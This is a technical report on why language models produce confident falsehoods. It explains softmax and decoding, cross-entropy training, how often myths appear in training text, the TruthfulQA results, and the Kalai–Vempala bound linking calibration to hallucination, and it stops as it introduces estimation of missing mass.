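# How Maximum Likelihood Training and RLHF Make False Statements Probable in Language Models

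## Token probabilities and the two ways a falsehood can be probable

A large language model writes text by estimating the probability of each possible next piece of text, choosing one, and repeating. These models answer many factual questions correctly, but their false answers sound just as fluent and confident. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe a test they ran on 11 May 2025 with DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model with 600 billion parameters. They asked it for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because Kalai was born in autumn.

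Later models did no better on a similar question. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a DeepSeek model were asked in November 2025 what "PGGB" stands for. Each gave a different wrong expansion, such as "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", and none declined to answer or asked for more context.

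### From tokens to answers

Models work with tokens, which are words or parts of words, drawn from a fixed vocabulary. Krishnamurthy (2026), in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, puts the usual vocabulary at 50,000 to 100,000 tokens. Given the text so far, the model computes a number for every token in the vocabulary, called a logit. Logits can be large or small, positive or negative, so a function called the softmax converts them into probabilities that add up to 1:

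pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The result is the next-token distribution. In Krishnamurthy's toy example, the text is "The dog chased" and the vocabulary has three tokens: "cat" with a logit of 2.0, "ball" with 1.0 and "car" with 0.1. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.11, which sum to 11.22, so the probabilities are 65.9%, 24.2% and 9.9%. Since an exponential is never zero, every token has some probability. Every false sentence therefore has some probability too, and the size of that probability is what matters.

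A separate rule, the decoding method, picks a token from the distribution. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities, so it picks "cat" about 66% of the time. Sampling can also use a temperature, a number that all the logits are divided by before the softmax. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. A temperature of 0.5 sharpens the distribution, so "cat" rises to 86%, and a temperature of 2 flattens it, so "cat" falls to 50%. (Krishnamurthy gives 90% and 46%, but those figures don't follow from the logits.) As the temperature approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding.

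The chosen token joins the text, and the model computes a new distribution for the next one. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product, by what probability theory calls the chain rule:

p(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

The bar means "given". Suppose a model answering a question about the capital of France gives "It" a probability of 30%, then "'s" 80%, then "Paris" 90%. The string "It's Paris" has a probability of 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.9, or 21.6%, ignoring the token that marks the end of the answer.

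Training determines the logits, and it usually has three stages. In pretraining, developers adjust the model to make a very large body of text as probable as possible, which produces the base model. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they train it the same way on example prompts paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train it to score highly on a reward learned from people's comparisons of answers.

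### What counts as a hallucination

The three birthdays are usually called hallucinations. Here, the word means a plausible but false statement that a model presents as fact, which is close to the "confident, plausible falsehoods" of Kalai and colleagues' 2026 paper. "Confident" refers to the wording, so the answer "03-07" is confident because it contains no hedge, whether the model gave it a probability of 90% or 0.25%.

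Other definitions of hallucination use criteria besides falsehood. *Hallucinations in LLMs*, a survey by Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), also counts content that contradicts itself or that the model fabricated without reliable grounds, so a lucky guess could qualify despite being true. Another common definition covers whatever the training data or the prompt does not support. Under that definition, a model that faithfully repeats a myth from its training text has not hallucinated, even though the myth is false.

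Researchers also distinguish intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the user's prompt, from extrinsic ones, which contradict the training data or the outside world. A wrong answer about Kalai's birthday is extrinsic. To illustrate the intrinsic kind, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten independent trials it answered 2 or 3, although the word in the prompt has only one D.

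### The string, the claim and the model's confidence

"The probability of the answer" can refer to at least three numbers, which can differ a great deal, but discussions of hallucination often treat them as one.

The chain rule gives the probability of a string, which is one exact sequence of tokens, but many strings can make the same claim. To continue the invented example, suppose "Paris" has a probability of 45%, "It's Paris" 21.6% and "France's capital is Paris" 18%. No single string reaches 50%, but together the three give the claim that the capital is Paris a probability of 84.6%. Someone who looked only at individual strings would therefore greatly underestimate the probability the model assigns to the claim.

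Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sampled ten answers to each question, grouped those that entailed one another, and computed the entropy, a measure of spread, over the groups. They treated high entropy as a warning that the answer was wrong. Across 30 combinations of tasks and models, entropy over meanings scored 0.790 and entropy over strings 0.691 at separating wrong answers from right ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Grouping by meaning takes judgement, though, and their method wrongly flagged a correct answer about the launch of a television service because it had put "1998" and "1 October 1998" into different groups.

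The third number is the model's confidence that a claim is true. One way to measure it, known as P(True), is to show the model a proposed answer beside some alternatives and measure the probability it gives to "True" as the next token. This confidence differs from the probability that the model will produce the claim unprompted. A model continuing a fairy tale may give a high probability to a sentence in which a wolf speaks, but we can't infer from that how it would answer if asked whether wolves can talk. Something similar can happen with sincere questions. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) first tested whether models had the correct knowledge and then measured the certainty of their outputs. They found cases in which a model with the right knowledge still gave a false answer with high certainty.

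P(True) is only one way to measure a model's confidence, and in Farquhar and colleagues' comparison it scored 0.698, barely better than spread over strings. But it seemed to improve with model size, and the largest models tested had 70 billion parameters, so the ranking may not hold for today's far stronger models.

### Scattered and concentrated error

Suppose someone asks a model for an obscure person's birthday, in the format day-month. The model assigns 10% probability to "I don't know" and spreads the remaining 90% evenly over 365 dates, so each date gets 0.9 / 365, or about 0.25%. The 364 wrong dates together hold 0.9 × 364 / 365, or about 89.8%. Sampling from this model therefore gives a false date about nine times in ten, although each particular false date is unlikely. The percentages are invented, but as Kalai and colleagues point out, every person has 364 wrong birthdays for each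 right one.

Although "I don't know" is about forty times as probable as any single date here, whether greedy decoding produces it depends on how the model splits dates into tokens. If each digit is its own token, the first token "1" has a probability of 29.6%, because 120 dates begin with a 1 (the 10th to the 19th of every month). The "I" of "I don't know" has only 10%, so greedy decoding picks the "1", and from there the answer can only be a date. By the chain rule, each of these dates still has a probability of 0.25%: 29.6% for the first digit, times one in ten for the second, times one in twelve for the month. If the model instead has one token for each two-digit day, no day token has a probability above 3.0%, so greedy decoding picks the "I" and abstains.

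The effect of temperature also depends on how answers are split into tokens. Lowering it to 0.5 cuts the probability of "I don't know" from 10% to 3.9% if digits are separate tokens, but raises it to 27.6% if days are whole tokens. Before the temperature was lowered, the distribution over complete answers was the same in both cases. This is a reason to be wary of the common advice to lower the temperature for factual questions, at least as a way to fix this kind of error.

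With a popular myth, unlike in the birthday example, one sentence can hold all the probability of a falsehood. Asked how much of their brains people use, a model might put 60% on "People use only 10% of their brains" and divide the other 40% among true answers. The total probability of a falsehood is lower than the 89.8% in the birthday example, but greedy decoding would produce the myth every time. A sentence's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it cannot exceed any of them. Each token in the myth therefore has a probability of at least 60% at its step, which makes it the top choice.

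This report calls these two patterns "scattered error" and "concentrated error", which are working labels, not established terms. In scattered error, false answers together receive much of the probability, though each one is improbable. In concentrated error, one particular false answer is highly probable. The probability of an answer here is the total over all wordings of the same claim; otherwise a myth with many phrasings would look like scattered error. The table compares the two examples.

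| | Obscure birthday (scattered) | Popular myth (concentrated) |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable false claim | about 0.25% | 60% |
| All false claims together | about 89.8% | 60% |
| Two samples agree on the same false claim | about 0.2% | 36% |

In practice, the last row means that repeating a question exposes scattered error, because the model's answers disagree, but does little to expose concentrated error, because the answers tend to agree.

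Farquhar and colleagues come closest to this division. They use "confabulation" for answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. They distinguish these from consistent errors that a model learned from erroneous data, such as common misconceptions, and acknowledge that their method does not help with systematically bad outputs. However, their categories match the working labels only loosely. In one of their examples, a model asked for the molecular target of the drug sotorasib sometimes answers KRAS G12C (correct) and sometimes KRAS G12D. The wrong answer is arbitrary in their sense, but with so few candidates it may still be probable.

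Definitions of hallucination can also implicitly favour one pattern. Krishnamurthy describes a hallucination as a false claim to which the model assigns high probability. Taken literally, this description excludes the birthday example, in which no single false claim has a high probability. His formula for the expected hallucination rate averages over all the outputs a model might produce, so it includes both patterns.

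The three birthdays given for Kalai look scattered, but three samples are weak evidence that probability was spread over many dates. Even a model that put 60% on one wrong date would give three different answers up to 35% of the time. Real distributions are also less even than the uniform one above, and 1 January is likely to be over-represented. The answers for the number of Ds in "DEEPSEEK" were more concentrated. Ten trials produced only two answers, both false, so at least one of them must have been quite probable.

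There is more systematic evidence for concentrated error. *Delusions of Large Language Models* (2025) sorts false answers by a belief score, in one case computed from the logits of a small Llama model on trivia questions, and calls those above a threshold "delusions". These answers persisted when the researchers prompted the model to reconsider. The psychiatric term suggests more of a mind than the measurement requires, but the category is close to concentrated error. *HACK* (2025) gives a rough idea of how common such cases are. It finds that between 9% and 43% of the hallucinations that models produced despite having the relevant knowledge came with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and how certainty was measured. These figures exclude questions like the obscure birthday, where the model has no knowledge to begin with.

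## What maximum likelihood rewards, and where truth is missing from it

Pretraining adjusts a model to make the training text as probable as possible, an objective called maximum likelihood. The calculation uses only the text and the model's probabilities, so true and false sentences count the same. Truth can still affect what the model learns, because true and false sentences differ in how often they occur and in the text around them.

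### The loss and its gradient

Training minimises a number called the loss. For one text x, the loss is −log p̂(x), where p̂(x) is the probability that the model gives to x. The logarithm is natural, which makes the unit the nat. A text with a probability of 90% has a loss of 0.105 nats, one with 50% has 0.693, and one with 1% has 4.605. The objective is the average loss:

L(p̂) = E[−log p̂(x)], with x drawn from p

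Here p is the distribution of text, or how often each possible text appears in the sources that developers collect from. By the chain rule, a document's loss is the sum of its tokens' losses, so training can work token by token.

This average is also known as cross-entropy or log loss. It splits into two parts:

L(p̂) = H(p) + KL(p‖p̂), where KL(p‖p̂) = Σₓ p(x) log(p(x) / p̂(x))

H(p) is the entropy of the text, which no change to the model can alter. The other part is the KL divergence, a measure of how far p̂ lies from p. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Minimising the loss therefore means bringing the model's distribution as close as possible to that of the text, which includes novels, jokes, advertisements and mistakes.

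Training does this in small steps, and the direction of each step depends on the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes as each logit changes. If the next token in the text is y, the loss at that position is −z_y + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). Differentiating gives:

- for the observed token, p̂ᵢ − 1
- for every other token, p̂ᵢ − 0

Each step moves the logits against the gradient, so the observed token's logit rises and all the others fall. Suppose the training text is "Einstein was born in Ulm", and the model has four candidates for the token after "in". The table shows one step of size 1, applied directly to the logits.

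| Next token | Resulting sentence | Probability before | Gradient | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ulm (observed) | true | 40% | −0.60 | 60.3% |
| Germany | true | 25% | +0.25 | 16.1% |
| Austria | false | 25% | +0.25 | 16.1% |
| 1879 | true | 10% | +0.10 | 7.5% |

The probabilities of "Germany" and "Austria" fall by the same amount because they started equal and neither was the observed token. The calculation doesn't use the "Resulting sentence" column. If the text had wrongly said "Austria", the same rule would have raised the probability of "Austria" and lowered that of "Ulm".

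Real training changes the model's weights rather than the logits directly. All predictions share those weights, so a training step on one sentence also changes the probabilities of others. Patterns in the text can therefore favour true sentences the model has never seen, but weight sharing adds no label for which sentences are true.

### The best possible model copies frequencies

The probability of "Germany" rises again when the model trains on another text that says Einstein was born in Germany. Over all the texts that begin the same way, the average gradient for token i is p̂ᵢ − qᵢ, where p̂ᵢ is the model's probability for i and qᵢ is the share of those texts in which i comes next. This average is zero for every token when p̂ᵢ always equals qᵢ, so the best possible model reproduces the conditional frequencies of the text.

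Now suppose that, among texts that complete a sentence about how much of the brain people use, 70% give the myth that it is 10% and 30% give the truth. A model that puts probability m on the myth and 1 − m on the truth has an average loss of −0.7 log m − 0.3 log(1 − m).

| Probability on the myth | Average loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 5% | 2.112 |
| 50% | 0.693 |
| 70% | 0.611 |
| 90% | 0.765 |

The loss is lowest when the model gives the myth a probability of 70%, so a model that fits its data perfectly still has this concentrated error. A model that gave the truth 95% would have more than three times the loss, and further training on the same text would push it back towards the myth.

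The frequencies depend on all the preceding text. A myth might appear in 70% of the web's sentences on a subject but only 5% of those that follow a page of a neuroscience textbook, and a model that fits both frequencies will answer differently in the two settings. A model can also learn falsehoods from text that isn't mistaken, such as fiction. When asked for a reasonable defence against a suspected vampire, GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, advised inviting the suspect in and then staking them, which is a plausible continuation of a vampire story.

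### TruthfulQA

The vampire question comes from *TruthfulQA*, a benchmark that Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) designed to elicit what they called imitative falsehoods, which are false answers that have a high likelihood under the training distribution. It has 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly, in 38 categories such as health, law and conspiracies. If the frequency argument is right, a larger model should fit the training text better and so repeat more of these falsehoods, even while it makes fewer mistakes in tasks such as multiplication.

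With the default prompt, the smallest GPT-3 model (350 million parameters) answered 37.0% of the questions truthfully, and the largest (175 billion) answered 20.4% truthfully. In GPT-Neo/J, a family of similar models trained on different data, the figure fell from 43.6% for the smallest model to 26.8% for the largest. The best result for any model was 58%, from the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, compared with 94% for a human participant. A prompt that encouraged the opposite lowered that model's score to 12.5%. The context had a large effect, as we would expect from the conditional frequencies.

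The trend calls for some caution because Lin and colleagues tested 437 of the questions on the largest GPT-3 and kept only those it did not consistently get right, which counts against that model. But the largest GPT-3 also had a lower truth score than the smallest on the 380 unfiltered questions, and GPT-Neo/J was not used in the filtering. The form of the questions is also unlikely to explain the trend, because larger models did better than smaller ones when Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia.

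The other reason is that an answer counted as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so "No comment" passed. Small models often passed by being uninformative. The largest GPT-3 gave answers that were both true and informative 18.2% of the time, slightly more than the smallest at 14.2%. Larger models gave more falsehoods mainly because they gave fewer uninformative answers.

An appendix to the benchmark reports that in three slightly later model families, Anthropic's model, Gopher and InstructGPT, truthfulness improved with size again among the largest versions. Their training also differed from the original GPT-3's. DeepMind had filtered Gopher's training text more heavily for high-quality and scientific sources, OpenAI had trained InstructGPT on human preferences, and Anthropic had trained its model to behave as if it had read a prompt encouraging honesty. Without that training, Anthropic's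 model again became less truthful with size. Later work cited by Kalai and colleagues found that RLHF and related methods reduce conspiracy theories and common misconceptions.

The 2021 result therefore no longer holds for large models in general. It still supports the narrower claim that training a model to fit unfiltered web text more closely does not stop it from repeating the myths in that text. TruthfulQA is less useful for testing this claim on current models, because its questions and answers have been public for five years and may be in those models' training data.

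### One wording against many

A myth can be a model's most probable answer even when most of the texts it learned from are correct. Suppose 40% of the texts that answer a question about swallowed chewing gum say "It stays in your stomach for seven years", always in those words. The other 60% answer correctly but are split evenly among five wordings, such as "Nothing much happens" and "You'll pass it in a few days", so each wording appears in 12% of the texts. A model that matches these frequencies gives the true answers a total probability of 60%, but the myth is still the most probable string. Greedy decoding will produce the myth if each answer begins with a different token, while sampling at a temperature of 1 would produce it only 40% of the time.

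Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, described this problem in multiple-choice tests, where researchers often take the most probable option as the model's answer. Asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada". But when the rare form "U.S. of A." replaced "USA", GPT-3 gave "Canada" the higher probability. Choosing the most probable option therefore favours answers with few paraphrases. Their correction divides an option's probability after the question by its probability after a generic phrase such as "the answer is:". With the largest GPT-3, this raised accuracy on one science test, OpenBookQA, from 33.2% to 58.0%, but lowered it on another, ARC-Easy, from 73.5% to 63.3%.

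Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, found a way to put an upper limit on how many wrong answers competition between wordings can explain. If the probability outside the listed options is smaller than the gap between the top two, competition cannot have changed the choice. For example, with "whirlpool bath" at 55% and "puddle" at 35%, the remaining 10% could not close the 20-point gap. In the chewing-gum example, if the options were the myth and one true wording, the remaining 48% would exceed the 28-point gap, so competition could have changed the choice.

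In their experiments, listing the options in the prompt and adding two worked examples ruled out any effect of competition between wordings on at least 95% of predictions by instruction-tuned models. But putting more probability on the options did not reliably improve accuracy, and it substantially reduced accuracy for some models that had only been pretrained. Competition between wordings is therefore a minor cause of error in a well-designed multiple-choice test. The chewing-gum problem remains for open-ended questions, which have no list of options to steer the model towards one wording.

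### Truth and falsehood at equal frequency

The frequency rule describes the optimum, but real models fall short of it, and may do so in a way that favours truth. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this by training small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems. In the main experiments, each problem appeared once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one, so a model that only copied frequencies would give the two equal probability.

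The result depended on the kind of error. When the errors were random, the correct solutions' share was 59.0% for a model with 86 million parameters. When all the errors for a type of problem came from one consistent false rule, the share was below half for models of every size, between 43.5% and 48.8%. False solutions tended to be a little shorter, which makes a string more probable, and the gap below half shrank when Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length.

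The preference for truth would have looked much larger under the usual test, which compares the correct solution with one false one. The 86-million-parameter model passed that test 87.4% of the time. But a model with no preference for truth could also pass it. If the model gave half the probability to the correct solution and spread the other half over many possible errors, the correct solution would be more probable than any single error. The 59.0% figure avoids this problem by adding up the probabilities of all the errors that the problem generator could have produced.

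The models with 3.5 to 26 million parameters showed no preference for truth even against random errors. Their shares were between 18.6% and 44.1%, partly because the models assigned some probability to strings that never occurred in training.

The 59.0% may arise because one rule covers all the correct solutions, whereas a model has to memorise random errors one by one. Krestnikov began with a version of this idea, but two experiments designed to confirm it did not, and one consistent false rule did lose out to the truth for reasons that remain unclear. Whatever the explanation, an even split would have had a lower loss on this training data, so the advantage for truth came from an imperfect fit. Since this is a single preprint about small models and mathematics, we can infer little from the exact percentage about models trained on the web. The result for consistent rules is more worrying,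 because popular myths are also consistent.

Truth can also matter because it helps a model predict what comes next. If false statements tend to appear together, one false statement makes others more likely to follow. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) built a toy version of this in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*. Each training example contained two statements, such as one about the capital of France and one about Churchill's nationality. In most examples both were correct, and in the rest the researchers filled in both answers at random.

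In one setting, 99% of the examples were correct and there were 512 possible answers. A model that ignores whether the first statement is true should give the correct second answer a probability of about 99%. A model that uses this information can predict the second answer better, because after a false first statement the second answer is random and the correct choice has a probability of only 1 in 512, or about 0.2%. The trained models first memorised the individual facts and later developed an internal signal that separated true statements from false ones, which lowered the loss.

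Maximum likelihood training can produce something like a representation of truth, but in this experiment "true" meant the answer that occurred most often in training, so the 70% myth would count as true. The lower loss also came from predicting more falsehoods after a falsehood, which the objective requires, though a user usually wants the opposite.

It is less clear how strongly false statements cluster in real text. Ravfogel and colleagues found that, in a collection of news articles, two event mentions in the same article were both labelled false about twice as often as chance would predict. But these labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so an accurate report that a strike did not take place would count as false. The finding is therefore only indirect evidence about false claims.

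### Frequent associations that the prompt rules out

Models can also depart from the optimum by relying too heavily on frequency. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prompt that asks whether Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein fits a description of a physicist who did not formulate special relativity. The answer is Fermi, but a model may choose Einstein because text about special relativity mentions him so often.

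Their theory treats the right and wrong answers as the ends of two paths, each of which runs from a cue in the prompt through an association learned in training. Roughly, it predicts:

P(wrong) / P(right) ≳ (frequency of wrong path / frequency of right path) × (confidence of wrong path / confidence of right path)

If the wrong path is more frequent and at least as confident, the wrong answer is more probable. This result depends heavily on the assumption that the rest of the prompt does not change the relative weight of the two cues. A model that matched the distribution of the text would account for every word in the prompt, including "not". So this kind of error, unlike the brain myth, comes from a poor fit, and a better fit should reduce it.

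To see whether such errors occur, Hu and colleagues wrote 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists and tested GPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek models on them without web access. Between 2.50% and 37.23% of the answers were wrong, depending on the model and how much it reasoned. Gemini had the lowest error rate, but a Gemini model had helped write the questions. When the prompt included profiles of both scientists, the error rate never exceeded 3.38%, and six of the eight configurations made no errors.

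Some of these errors occur when a model knows the facts it needs but fails to use them correctly. GPT-5.2, at a high reasoning setting, got 10.26% of the questions wrong. In 53% of those cases, it correctly answered separate questions about both of the facts it needed.

The evidence that frequency was responsible is much weaker. The researchers had no access to the training data, so they estimated each scientist's fame from the length, links and page views of Wikipedia articles. If models simply favoured famous names, they should have made more errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, but they made fewer (8.20% against 13.52% for the same GPT-5.2 configuration). Hu and colleagues suggest that the cause is the association between a person and a particular award, institution or field, which fame does not measure. That may be right, but no one can confirm it without counting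 those associations in the training text. The models had also completed every stage of training, so we cannot tell from this experiment how much pretraining contributed.

### Why it is cheap to put probability on falsehoods

Forward KL, with the data distribution p first, penalizes a model much more for giving almost no probability to text that occurs than for giving some probability to text that never occurs. Suppose a model matches a body of entirely true text, and then 10% of the probability of every answer is moved to falsehoods that never occur in the text. Each true answer keeps 90% of its probability, so the loss rises by −log 0.9, or about 0.105 nats per answer, no matter which falsehoods receive the 10%. For a 20-token answer, that is about 0.005 nats per token. The increase is smaller if some of the 10% goes to text that does occur.

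A model that puts no probability on falsehoods can still have a higher loss than the previous model if it almost rules out one true answer. If that answer makes up 1% of the text and the model gives it a probability of one in a billion, the average loss rises by about 0.15 nats. If the probability were zero, the loss would be infinite.

| Change to a model that matches true text | Increase in average loss | Probability of a false answer |
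|---|---|---|
| Move 10% to falsehoods | 0.105 nats | 10% |
| Move 50% to falsehoods | 0.693 nats | 50% |
| Give one 1% answer a probability of one in a billion | about 0.15 nats | 0% |
| Give one 1% answer a probability of zero | infinite | 0% |

Reversing the divergence to KL(p̂‖p) would reverse the penalties. Giving any probability to text that never occurs would make the divergence infinite, while dropping the 1% answer would add only 0.010 nats. Pretraining can't simply switch to this version because calculating it requires the probability of the model's own outputs under p, and developers have only samples from p.

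*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) describes log loss as a measure of coverage. To do well, a model must give some probability to as much of the real text as possible. A model that could perfectly distinguish real text from everything else would not need to spread its probability any further, but an uncertain model does. If it has no information about someone's birthday, an even spread over 365 dates has an average loss of 5.90 nats, while putting 90% on one guess and spreading the rest evenly has an average loss of about 8.18. The objective therefore favours the even spread, which scatters nearly all of the probability across wrong dates.

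Maximum likelihood favours "I don't know" only where people tend to write it. A sentence that begins "She was born on" nearly always continues with a date, so the best possible model will continue it with a date too.

Developers commonly reduce excessive spread during decoding, by cutting off the least probable tokens or lowering the temperature. Cao and colleagues note that this improves the quality of the text but reduces its diversity and increases the log loss. Developers therefore accept a worse score on the training objective in exchange for better text. But cutting off improbable tokens doesn't remove every kind of falsehood. It would leave the brain myth in place, and it can't filter out wrong birthdays when the model gives every date the same probability.

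### Would a perfect fit to true text ever be wrong?

If all the training text were true, a model whose distribution p̂ exactly matched the text's distribution p would never produce a falsehood. This is a serious objection to blaming maximum likelihood for false statements. Kalai and colleagues accept that this optimal model would make no errors, but they reply that reaching it would take a prohibitive amount of data.

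Developers have only a finite sample from p. The model with the lowest loss on that sample would assign each training document a probability equal to its observed frequency, and zero to all other text. If the documents were true, this model would make no errors, but it could only reproduce those documents, and its loss on any new document would be infinite. A useful model must also assign probability to text outside the sample, and the sample has to determine which text.

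Correct spelling and arithmetic follow patterns, so a model can learn them from examples and apply them to new cases. Birthdays don't follow such a pattern. If a person's birthday is missing from the sample and nothing in it hints at the date, 365 different models, each assigning probability 1 to a different date, would fit the sample equally well. Only one of them would be correct, and training on that sample would not favor it over the others.

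More data helps, but slowly, because rare items keep turning up. Cao and colleagues consider items whose frequencies follow a power law, in which the i-th most common item has a frequency proportional to 1/i^α. In a sample of m items, the share that occur exactly once falls as m^(1/α − 1). For words in a collection of stories, they measured α at 1.114, which gives an exponent of about −0.10. Cutting the share to a tenth would then take about ten billion times as much data. For computer code, with α at 1.5, it would take about a thousand times as much. These figures are for words and code tokens, and it is a plausible assumption that facts follow a similar law.

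The objection is therefore right about unlimited data, but we can't infer from it how a model will behave with the data that developers can collect. For that case, Kalai and colleagues derive a lower bound on errors that holds even when the training text contains no errors. They expect higher error rates in practice, since real training text contains errors and half-truths. More text of the same kind might eventually supply a missing birthday, but if 70% of it repeats the brain myth, the best possible model will still assign the myth a probability of 70%.

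## Why a calibrated model errs on facts it has seen once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) introduced the lower bound on errors. One of its examples is a post about Alexa Wilkins eating a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. Suppose half of all such lunch posts describe lunches that don't appear in the training data. If a model matches the frequencies of the text, about half of its own lunch posts must also describe lunches that aren't in its training data. Nearly all the lunches it could make up never took place, and it has no information to identify the ones that did. About half of its lunch posts will therefore be false, even if every post in the training data was true.

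Kalai and colleagues later extended this argument to cover prompts and answers such as "I don't know". The argument has three premises: facts missing from the training data keep appearing in the text, the training data doesn't indicate which unseen statements are true, and the model is calibrated, which here means roughly that it gives unseen statements as much probability as they have in the text.

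### What calibration requires

A model is calibrated if about 70% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 70% are right, and likewise for other probabilities. Calibration doesn't require much knowledge. A weather forecaster who gives the annual average chance of rain every day is calibrated, because it rains about that often. A model that gives each of 365 birthdays a probability of 1/365 is also calibrated, because one date in 365 is right.

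Kalai and Vempala adapt this idea to models that generate text. Take all the claims to which the model gives some probability z. The model is calibrated if those claims have an average probability of z in the text that the training data came from, and if this holds for every z:

E[p(y) | p̂(y) = z] = z

As before, p is the distribution of the text and p̂ is the model's. The definition applies to claims, and the probability of a claim is the sum of the probabilities of all its wordings. It doesn't apply to single tokens because a model can be calibrated on those and still produce mostly gibberish. Kalai and Vempala point out that this is true of trigram models, which predict each word from the previous two.

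This definition compares the model with text, so it concerns truth only if the text is true. In the earlier example, the model that gave the brain myth a probability of 70% was perfectly calibrated, even though the myth is false.

The later papers need only a much weaker condition, which checks the model at a single threshold. Let T be the set of answers to which the model gives a probability above the threshold. The measure of miscalibration is

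δ = |p̂(T) − p(T)|

If the answers in T make up 80% of what the model produces but only 70% of real text, δ is 0.10. Anyone with samples of both can estimate δ by counting how often those answers appear in each.

### Why a low loss makes δ small

To see why pretraining tends to make δ small, suppose we multiply the probability of every answer in T by a number s and then rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to 1 again. The total before rescaling is Z = s × p̂(T) + 1 − p̂(T), and the average loss becomes

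L(s) = L(1) − p(T) log s + log Z

At s = 1, the derivative of this loss is p̂(T) − p(T), and its absolute value is δ. If δ is not zero, some other value of s gives a lower loss. In the example with 80% and 70%, the best value is s = 0.583, which brings the model's share down to 70% and lowers the loss by 0.028 nats. If a model is at a minimum of the loss, changing s cannot improve it, so its δ must be zero.

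The derivation assumes that the model is flexible enough to make this adjustment, which is plausible for a large neural network. It also uses the average loss over all text, whereas developers can only minimise the loss on a sample. A model that has memorised its training set can look calibrated on that set and be badly miscalibrated on new text.

### Using a language model to judge answers

Kalai and colleagues then show that generating valid answers is at least as hard as recognising them. They divide the plausible answers into a set V of |V| valid answers and a set E of |E| errors. They imagine a test in which half the items are valid answers drawn from real text and half are errors drawn uniformly from E. Any language model can be used to classify these items by labelling an answer "valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, which is the probability each error would have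 if all the probability were spread evenly over E. The same threshold defines T.

If err is the probability that the model generates an error, and err_iiv is the share of test items it labels wrongly (iiv stands for "is it valid"), then

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The proof considers the two ways to mislabel an item:

- **Accepting an error.** Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test. If the model accepts it, the model also generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice as much. Accepted errors therefore contribute at least twice their share of the test to err.
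- **Rejecting a valid answer.** Suppose the valid answers that the model rejects make up a share r of real text, and so r/2 of the test. They all lie at or below the threshold, so by the definition of δ the model must put at least r − δ of its own probability there. At most |V| valid answers lie in that region, each with a probability of at most 1/|E|, so valid answers account for at most |V|/|E| of it. The remainder, at least r − δ − |V|/|E|, goes to errors.

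Adding the two contributions gives the bound. With prompts, |V| becomes the largest number of valid answers to any prompt, and |E| becomes the smallest number of errors for any prompt.

The bound can come close to the true error rate. Suppose people ask equally often about the birthdays of 100 people, and the text always answers with the right date. The model has learned 80 of the birthdays and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates for each of the other 20. Each of those dates has a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects them all, including the 20 right ones. It mislabels 20% of the valid answers, which make up half the test, and none of the errors, so err_iiv is 10%. Each prompt has two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", so the bound is 20% − 2/364, or 19.5%. The actual error rate is 19.9%.

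The model could also treat the 20 unknown people in other ways:

| Answer for the 20 unknown people | Error rate | δ | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 365 dates, evenly | 19.9% | 0 | 1.18 nats |
| Always "I don't know" | 0% | 20% | infinite |
| One guessed date, with certainty | about 19.9% | about 19.9% | infinite |

A model must be miscalibrated to avoid these errors, but miscalibration alone doesn't prevent them. The model that always guesses one date is miscalibrated and still wrong. The word "miscalibrated" is also misleading for the model that abstains. Its δ is 20% because it writes "I don't know" where the text would give a date, and most users would want it to do that. Kalai and colleagues therefore write that models trained to avoid hallucination should be poorly calibrated in this sense.

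Training for the validity test also has an advantage over pretraining, because it includes examples labelled as errors, but these labels don't help with arbitrary facts. Suppose the training data never mentions a person's birthday, and the judge accepts k of the 365 dates. It will reject the right date with probability 1 − k/365 and accept, on average, a share k/365 of the wrong ones. Right and wrong dates each make up half of the test, so the expected error rate is ½ × (1 − k/365) + ½ × k/365, which is 50% for every k.

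### Estimating how much the training data has missed

If a judge gets half of the test items wrong for people it has never seen, then 2 × err_iiv is at least roughly the share of questions about those people. No one can count this share, called the missing mass, directly, but Alan Turing found a way to estimate it, which I. J. Good published in 1953.

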